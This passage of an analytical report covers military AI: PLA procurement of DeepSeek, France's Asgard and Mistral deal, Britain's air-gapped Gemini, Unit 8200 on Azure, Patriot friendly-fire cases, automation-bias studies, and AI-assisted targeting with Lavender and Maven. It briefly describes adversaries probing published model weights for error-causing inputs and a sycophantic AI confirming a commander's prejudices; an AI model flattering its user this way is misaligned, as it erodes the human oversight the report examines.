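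Later notices name particular models. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a system that would use DeepSeek to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another notice was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A third, from a research laboratory, was for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, for modelling work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the chip requests were for computers on the buyer's own premises. This is consistent with isolated use but does not prove it, because on-site computers can still be connected to the internet. At least one unit wanted to rent time on a supplier's supercomputer instead.

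Both state-owned and private contractors install these models. CSET examined 2,857 AI contract awards and found that state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties won the most work. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which is cleared for classified projects and builds its computers mainly around chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Domestic chips reduce the risk that a foreign supplier tampers with the hardware or cuts off deliveries.

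Published weights protect a user against the developer, but they also help an enemy. US intelligence can download the same DeepSeek model and spend months looking for inputs that cause errors. The PLA can keep its own adaptations secret, but an attack that works on the original model will often work on an adapted one. Isolation doesn't prevent this, because the enemy doesn't need access to the PLA's copy.

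Cheung and Lau cite Chinese military researchers who worry that open-source components could expose code, leak data or let an adversary manipulate the system. Other researchers found that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Researchers who favour wide use propose extra verification, hidden marks that make a model traceable, and stricter logins. These measures would help control who uses a model and show where a copy came from, but they would not correct its bad advice.

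### Warnings about leaks through AI tools

Chinese officials also worry about soldiers and scientists leaking secrets through ordinary AI apps. The military newspaper PLA Daily gave an example in July 2026 in an article whose title means "Don't let the 'AI helper' become a gap for leaks" (何 and 陈 (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口*). A soldier in a People's Armed Police unit in Guangxi wanted a better training plan and was about to type his unit's fitness standards and scoring rules into an app on his phone. His platoon leader stopped him, explaining that someone could piece together sensitive information from a series of such questions.

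The platoon leader let the soldier keep the app but told him to ask general questions instead, such as how to breathe on a five-kilometre run. The unit then issued cards listing ten things to think about before using AI and ten to check before entering anything. The story is so tidy that it may have been embellished for the newspaper, but the unit evidently expects its members to use commercial AI if it issues such cards. Allowing such use is more realistic than a total ban, although it relies on tired soldiers to recognise what is sensitive.

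The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has described a leak in which a scientific worker uploaded sensitive data to an AI app to produce a research report, according to SpaceWar. In June 2026 the ministry also warned about relay services, which pass questions from users in China to foreign models. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) explains that developers in mainland China use these services because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users there. Whoever runs a relay could copy everything that passes through it. The trade suggests that many Chinese developers still consider the American models worth the risk.

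The ministry also worries about the hacking abilities of foreign models. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September 2026 the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a sharp rise in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. If he is right about their abilities, air gaps and quick repairs to the systems behind them will become more valuable.

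### Chinese military writing on human control

PLA Daily has repeatedly promised that machines will not replace commanders. An article it published on New Year's Eve 2024 said AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The PLA Daily article argued that commanders can improvise and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within limits set in advance.

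This promise applies more to generals than to the people operating weapons. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* surveyed Chinese military writing and found that most writers wanted humans to stay in command, especially of strategy, but to have only limited control over machines in combat. In 2022 another PLA Daily article, described in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), called keeping a human in the loop an intermediate stage and predicted that militaries would move to a human on the loop. A commander could therefore keep authority over a campaign while drone swarms attacked without anyone approving each shot.

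Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA values decision-support systems partly because it sees its officers as weak and hopes the software will compensate. But the officers who most need a machine's advice are probably the least able to tell when it is wrong. They may have the authority to reject a proposal but lack the knowledge or confidence to do so.

In June 2026 PLA Daily warned that a sycophantic AI model, one that tends to agree with its user, could reinforce a commander's prejudices, ignore alternatives and confirm a choice he had already made, according to the South China Morning Post. This is a good objection to treating human approval as a safeguard, because a commander who asks a model to check his plan may get his own opinion back, with supporting arguments, and become more certain of it. The danger is probably greater in a military where subordinates are also reluctant to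 disagree.

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can still keep its promise. Newspaper articles are weak evidence of practice. They show what the leadership wants soldiers to believe, and sometimes what worries it, but not how long an officer gets to study a target.

### How much outsiders can know about China

How Chinese military AI works and how widely the PLA has deployed it are state secrets. Purchase notices are useful because the PLA wrote them for its own suppliers and had a practical reason to be specific. However, they show what a unit wanted, not whether the product worked or anyone used it. The CSET collection excludes classified notices, which probably cover the most important systems. The originals are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check the translations or look for missing context.

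Counts of PLA tenders that mention DeepSeek vary. Reuters saw a dozen from 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025), while Cheung and Lau found dozens within six months. Reuters also examined patents and research papers but could not establish whether all of the products existed, The Jerusalem Post reported. China's defence ministry and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

The PLA is known to be trying out DeepSeek for many purposes, and some units probably use it every day. There is almost no public evidence about how well the PLA's classified networks are isolated, how often its models make mistakes or whether officers overrule them.

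Chinese researchers can learn much more about US military AI than foreign researchers can about the PLA's. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) uses Pentagon directives, a congressional hearing and American press reports to criticise US oversight of classified AI. It argues that a person's approval means little unless, among other things, investigators can later examine records of how the decision was made. The argument applies equally to the PLA, but a foreign researcher could not tell from public documents whether the PLA meets these conditions.

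### France's agency and classified supercomputer

France decided to build much of its military AI within the defence ministry. In March 2024 the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced an agency to do this, AMIAD, and the most powerful classified AI supercomputer in Europe. In *Ordre du jour*, Lecornu (2024) said AMIAD would meet some of the forces' needs alone and develop other systems with French companies. Research Professional News reported a planned staff of 300 and a budget of about €300 million a year.

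The ministry inaugurated the supercomputer, called Asgard, in September 2025 in Suresnes, just outside Paris. It stands in a hardened military site and is meant for training and running models that cannot leave a secure environment, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*. Unlike a buyer of finished models, France can train a model on secret sonar recordings without sending them to a company's data centre, and its engineers know what went into at least that stage of the training.

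French ownership is not complete. The Ministère des Armées, France's defence ministry, ordered the machine from Orange, a French telecommunications company, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which is American. A foreign manufacturer cannot easily access an isolated machine, but France may still need its spare parts and software repairs. C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024) reported that Lecornu also planned to share some of the computer's capacity with civilian users. Sharing makes good use of an expensive machine, but every outside project needs a way to move its data in and its results out.

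For language models, France turned to Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of some of its models. AMIAD and Mistral signed a first memorandum in March 2025. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, which the ministry announced on 8 January 2026. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* lists data analysis, staff work and operational decisions among the agreement's purposes. AMIAD oversees the agreement, so the ministry can test what Mistral delivers with engineers whose jobs do not depend on the company.

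A weakness of this arrangement is that AMIAD develops AI, promotes its use and helps judge whether it is good enough. An engineer who finds a serious fault in a favoured project would have to report it within the same ministry. Parliament provides some outside scrutiny, and its defence committee questioned AMIAD's director in January 2025. But the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing opens with a warning that missing the AI revolution would be dramatic for French security, so members seem to have been at least as worried about falling behind as about errors.

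France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones that stay under a commander's control. The ethics committee of the Ministère des Armées recommended this distinction in 2021. Electronic jamming will make the distinction harder to maintain. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told the ministry that AI gives a drone some autonomy so that it can reach its target in any environment. If jamming has cut the drone's radio link, nobody can call it back, and the last human decision is made at launch.

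### Britain's isolated Google cloud and JSP 936

Britain chose to buy a foreign company's technology and isolate it. In September 2025 Google announced a £400 million contract to supply the Ministry of Defence with the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. This is a set of servers and software that a customer can install in its own data centre. Google designed it to run without ever connecting to the internet or to Google's own cloud. Google also offers its Gemini models on it.

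Google therefore could not switch the system off remotely, even if it fell out with the British government or the US government ordered it to end the service. It could stop sending updates and repairs, in which case the system would keep working but gradually become less secure and fall behind newer models. Britain would have months to find a replacement instead of losing the service overnight, but it would still depend on an American company.

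Britain is more open than China or France about the standards its models have to meet. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), which tells staff how to put the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess a system's risks throughout its life. Systems must also be demonstrably reliable, and users must understand them well enough for their role.

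Unlike accreditation, these requirements oblige a reviewer to ask how often a model is wrong and whether the officer reading its output knows that. They apply on both isolated and ordinary networks. Their weakness is that the ministry both writes the rules and judges whether it has followed them. Outsiders can read JSP 936 but usually not the assessment of a classified system, so they can't tell whether a team tested its model thoroughly or only completed the paperwork.

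Britain's 2022 policy on human control opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". This wording allows the level of involvement to differ between a missile defence system, which may have seconds to react, and a planned air strike. It also leaves the Ministry of Defence free to decide how much involvement each context requires.

### Unit 8200's recordings on Microsoft's cloud

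Israel's military has its own capable engineers. In March 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic spying agency, had been building a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations. But the unit also used a commercial cloud, because it needed far more storage than it had.

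The same three outlets revealed the arrangement on 6 August 2025, citing leaked Microsoft documents and sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. In late 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving large amounts of secret material to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. From 2022 the unit used a separate, specially secured area of Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though not all of it necessarily came from the unit. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes.

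How much Microsoft knew is disputed. The company said Nadella attended only the end of the meeting and did not learn what the unit planned to store. Its engineers had worked with the unit on security, and some reportedly understood that the data included raw intelligence. In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It later emerged that executives worried some staff in Israel had not told the reviewers everything they knew.

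Microsoft ordered a second review, by an American law firm, nine days after the August report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Microsoft had disabled certain services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because the company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own emails, contracts and accounts, and had not opened the customer's files.

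Microsoft ran the computers that held the recordings, so it could do what Anthropic could not do with Claude on a classified US network. But it acted more than three years after the storage began, and only after journalists told it what to look for. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. The withdrawal probably made the surveillance less convenient for a time, but it did not delete the recordings, and an Israeli official said it had not harmed the military's capabilities.

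Israel's military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, but this denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own findings. The practical case for using Azure was strong, because a large cloud company can add storage faster than an army can build data centres and may have better security staff. Intelligence sources also told the reporters that the system had helped prevent attacks on Israelis.

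### National ownership, access to the best models and outside scrutiny

Each of these arrangements has a drawback. France has the firmest control over its suppliers, but if Mistral falls behind American or Chinese companies, French officers will have to work with a weaker model or the ministry will have to buy abroad. The ministry would find it hard to drop a national company in which it had invested so much. Britain can use models from Google, one of the world's leading developers, but only in the versions Google agrees to supply. Open-weight models offer some of both advantages, since nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on an isolated server. France and Britain could use them too, but they would have to accept that their enemies can study the same weights.

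Isolation makes outside scrutiny harder, whoever owns the model. Unit 8200's arrangement was the least isolated, and it is the only case here in which outsiders uncovered a secret use and a supplier then stopped its part in it. This happened because Microsoft employees had access to documents and were willing to leak them, and because the company had published terms and could be embarrassed for not enforcing them. A French engineer at Suresnes could also leak documents, but no supplier could then cut off the service. In China a leaker could face execution, since courts there have sentenced people to death for passing on state secrets.

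This does not justify storing intercepted calls on a commercial cloud, which gives foreign spies another target. The people recorded were protected only once the company was under pressure. France and Britain could instead give cleared inspectors from outside their defence ministries access to the isolated networks, with the power to test models and report error rates to parliament. The inspectors would need to examine real decisions as well as the software, because testing the model alone would not show whether officers had time to disagree with it.

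## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on trust in automation

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot missiles, killing three airmen. British and American investigators later published unusually detailed findings on what the crews saw and how long they had to decide. The Patriot computer followed programmed rules rather than using a trained AI model. But its crews had much the same job as an officer who approves an AI system's proposals, because they had to decide whether to believe a machine that labelled something hostile.

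### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies the object by its flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop.

According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works in lower and much busier skies, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles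 arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on such automation, but could not persuade the Army to be more cautious.

In 2003 Patriot crews were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They were not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

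### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile, coming straight at them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile instantly killed both men in the Tornado.

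The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that several safeguards had failed before that minute began. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

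The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They knew little about what else was flying nearby. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". This isolation was accidental, but it weakened human control because the crew lacked facts they could have used to overrule the computer.

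US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This seems fair, because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. They had the authority to hold their fire, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

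### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

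On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile, and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later another battery also reported a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

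The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post reported instead that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account is probably better informed, since he studied the incidents for the Army and discussed them with the officer who had led its inquiry.

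If Hawley is right, the officer gave his approval without realising it. The commanders had added a human decision, but the switch for it had a name that suggested preparation rather than approval.

The second battery's report was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. Hawley likewise attributes the false track to radar interference. If the two batteries' radars produced it together, the second battery helped cause the error, and its report could not confirm the first battery's.

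### Why most "hostile" labels can be wrong

If nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the times it labels something hostile. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged.

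Suppose that the system labels all nine missiles correctly but also labels a small share of the friendly flights as hostile. The share of hostile labels that are wrong is then:

friendly flights labelled hostile ÷ (friendly flights labelled hostile + enemy missiles labelled hostile)

The Board published no misidentification rate, and its full report is classified, so the rates in the first column are assumptions.

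| Share of friendly flights labelled hostile | Friendly flights labelled hostile | Enemy missiles labelled hostile | Share of hostile labels that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 0.022% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.005% | 2 | 9 | 18% |

About four in five hostile labels would be wrong in these conditions, but a crew told that the system correctly recognises 99.9% of friendly flights might reasonably think that a hostile label is almost certainly right.

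The last row matches the nine missiles and two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries actually fired at. The true rate of misidentification was probably higher than 0.005%, because the row includes only errors that ended in a launch. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

A hostile label is much more reliable in a heavy missile attack. With 500 enemy missiles and 500 friendly flights, a system that mislabelled 0.1% of friendly flights would on average make less than one such error, alongside 500 correct hostile labels, so the crew would be right to trust it. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited that kind of attack but was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003. A crew therefore needs to know how many friendly aircraft are in the area to judge how likely a hostile label is to be correct.

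Holding fire is also dangerous. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says that Patriot destroyed all nine of the missiles it engaged and undoubtedly saved many lives. In 1991, a Patriot system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

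### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias can make people act on a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. People make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human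 analyst, whether it was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI system, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they recognize its limits as they learn more.

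This is only moderate evidence of automation bias, because changing an answer was often the right thing to do. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain, because only 25 participants answered both of the study's AI quiz questions correctly.

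In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI system's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

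Cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of all rounds counted, and civilians in 45%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion because, judging by the number of rounds, they appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

The study gives some reassurance that future officers are not especially gullible, but it is weaker evidence that military training made the difference. The cadets were American volunteers tested in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and were tested in 2022. Cadets also choose a military career, so they may have differed from other students before they arrived. During the test, the cadets were not tired or in danger, and no superior was waiting for an answer.

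### What reduces automation bias

Making a system more accurate does not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The accurate aid may still produce better results overall, but its users are less prepared for its failures.

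Explanations do not always help either. According to a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review says the best designs make people think critically and check the machine's output independently. The advisers in the aircraft experiments only labelled a plane friendly or hostile. A language model can add paragraphs of fluent reasoning, which might make an officer more confident without giving him anything to check.

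Patriot crews also had to stay alert during long periods when nothing happened. A US general told Hawley's laboratory that their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at this kind of supervision, and he is no longer sure what training for it would be adequate.

After 2003, the Army added checks before a Patriot launch, gave battalion headquarters better radio links and updated the software that identifies aircraft. It also taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors continued in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

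### People also misidentify targets

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people also make such mistakes without it. In April 2002 two American F-16 pilots killed four Canadian soldiers. DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (2002) reports that an investigation blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline. On the day of the Tornado shootdown, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that investigators found the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, and cited poor communications and a changed battle plan.

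The best-known case is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its automated combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. They fired within four minutes after the plane appeared on radar. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is correct.

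Ding's more detailed account makes that interpretation doubtful, because the crew may never have understood what Aegis was showing. The display did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. An engineer who had served on ships with similar systems had unsuccessfully argued for such an indicator during development. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and later assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. An operator who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

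The Vincennes shootdown is therefore good evidence that people can misidentify a target even when the machine is right. It also supports the argument that better design can help, since an altitude indicator and a warning about the changed track number might have prevented the error.

A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets for anti-ship missiles and fired at both, Task & Purpose reported. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that they also blamed a lack of training with the rest of the carrier group.

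### Approval without time or information

An operator who knows only that a computer has labelled something hostile cannot tell which labels are wrong. If the system mislabelled 0.1% of friendly flights in the Iraq example, approving every hostile label would mean firing at 41 friendly aircraft, refusing every one would let nine missiles through, and guessing would produce some of both mistakes.

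A Patriot operator's approval is useful when he can find out something the computer did not take into account, such as the planned routes of returning aircraft, and has time to act on it. The same applies to an officer approving targets proposed by an AI system, even if he has hours instead of one minute.

When the person who must approve a launch lacks time and information, the requirement for approval mainly determines whom to blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre because he had not aborted the missile after launch, although Central Command said nobody would face discipline. Hawley complains that the US requirement for "positive human control" has often meant little more than somebody sitting at the controls. Delivering the Patriot battery's radio equipment on time would probably have protected the Tornado's crew better than the Patriot crew's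 right to refuse to fire did.

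## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Officers who approve targets from an AI system usually have longer than the minute a Patriot crew had in 2003, but they may have hundreds of targets to review. Israel used such systems in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States used them against Iran from 28 February 2026. In both wars, officials said that people made the decisions. Critics mostly accept that a person approved each strike, but doubt that the person had enough time and information to refuse.

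### From sensor data to a strike

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best documented system of this kind. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, including satellites, drones and radar. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can then compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could attack a target, and order the strike from the same screen.

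*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the older procedure that US forces must still follow to choose targets. Someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Puts images, radar tracks and reports on one map | Decide where to point sensors and which data to load |
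| Detection | Labels objects that look like military equipment | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Nomination | Brings in the site's entry from the intelligence database | Keep the entry up to date and propose the target |
| Ranking | Sorts targets by importance and suggests weapons | Set the priorities and choose an option |
| Legal review | Reportedly assesses the legal grounds for a strike | Judge whether the attack would be lawful |
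| Approval | Displays the evidence | Approve or refuse |
| Strike | Passes the order to the chosen unit | Launch the weapon |
| Damage assessment | Reviews reports of the damage and proposes new targets | Decide whether to attack again |

The Decoder attributes the claim about legal grounds to the Guardian. It is unknown how much the military's lawyers rely on the software's assessment.

People act at every step, but they rely heavily on the work of the people before them. If a file lists a school as a naval workshop, a lawyer can decide whether attacking a naval workshop would be lawful, but she will not discover that the building is a school unless something in the file makes her suspicious. The commander has the same problem, so a database error can get past several people who each do their job properly.

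### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli system, proposed people rather than objects as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. Fortune (2024) reported that the system scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad members, including low-ranking ones.

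The Conversation describes two other systems that worked alongside Lavender: Habsora, also known as the Gospel, which proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a person Lavender had marked returned home, often to his family.

Early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring them to study the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp". He said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that the person was a man. The army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

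If these figures are right, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. About 3,700 of the people on it would have been there by mistake. Checking that a target was male would remove women marked by mistake, but not men. The error rate also excludes relatives and neighbours, who could die in a strike on a home even when Lavender had identified the target correctly.

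The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, and described its software as tools that help analysts gather and study information. Nover points out in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

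The two accounts differ mainly in how much checking they say officers did. Software that scores people and leaves an officer to approve the result is formally an aid to analysts, but if the officer checks only that the target is male, the software has in practice identified the operative.

Fortune could not verify what the unnamed officers said, and the Israeli military has not published records that would confirm or disprove it. In 2025 the same journalists revealed that Unit 8200 stored Palestinian phone calls in the cloud, and Microsoft confirmed parts of that story despite a military denial. This makes it more believable that the journalists have well-placed sources and that the military had enough data to score people on this scale, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second or 10% figures.

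At least one senior officer appears to have wanted faster approvals. According to Progressive Hub, a book on military AI described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and journalists later identified its author as the head of an Israeli intelligence unit. The book shows what he wanted, but is weaker evidence of what his officers did.

### Maven and its language models in Iran

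As the United States prepared to attack Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, two people familiar with its use told the Washington Post. Its language model was Anthropic's Claude. According to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), most parts of the military were using Maven with Claude daily.

Language models do a different job from the image-recognition models in Maven. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US mapping intelligence agency, said language models could take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. They also let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English and get possible plans. An unnamed official from the same agency estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

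The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described a more modest role for Claude. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he told CBS News the Pentagon used it to summarise documents and improve logistics. This is compatible with the Post's account, since summaries can influence which sites officers nominate. But nobody outside the government knows how often Claude proposed targets and how often it only summarised material about targets that people had already chosen.

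xAI's Grok may also have been involved. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited it in a sworn statement with helping to fire 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. CSIS, however, found that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language model, and did not know whether any other company's model would be added. Perhaps Grok ran in separate software. Stanley was also trying to help xAI's data centres survive a pollution lawsuit, so he had a reason to emphasise how important Grok was.

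### Where the 1,000 and 13,000 come from

The Sentinel reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One (2026) gives the same number from fact sheets and other statements by military units. The count includes every target the military hit, regardless of how it chose them.

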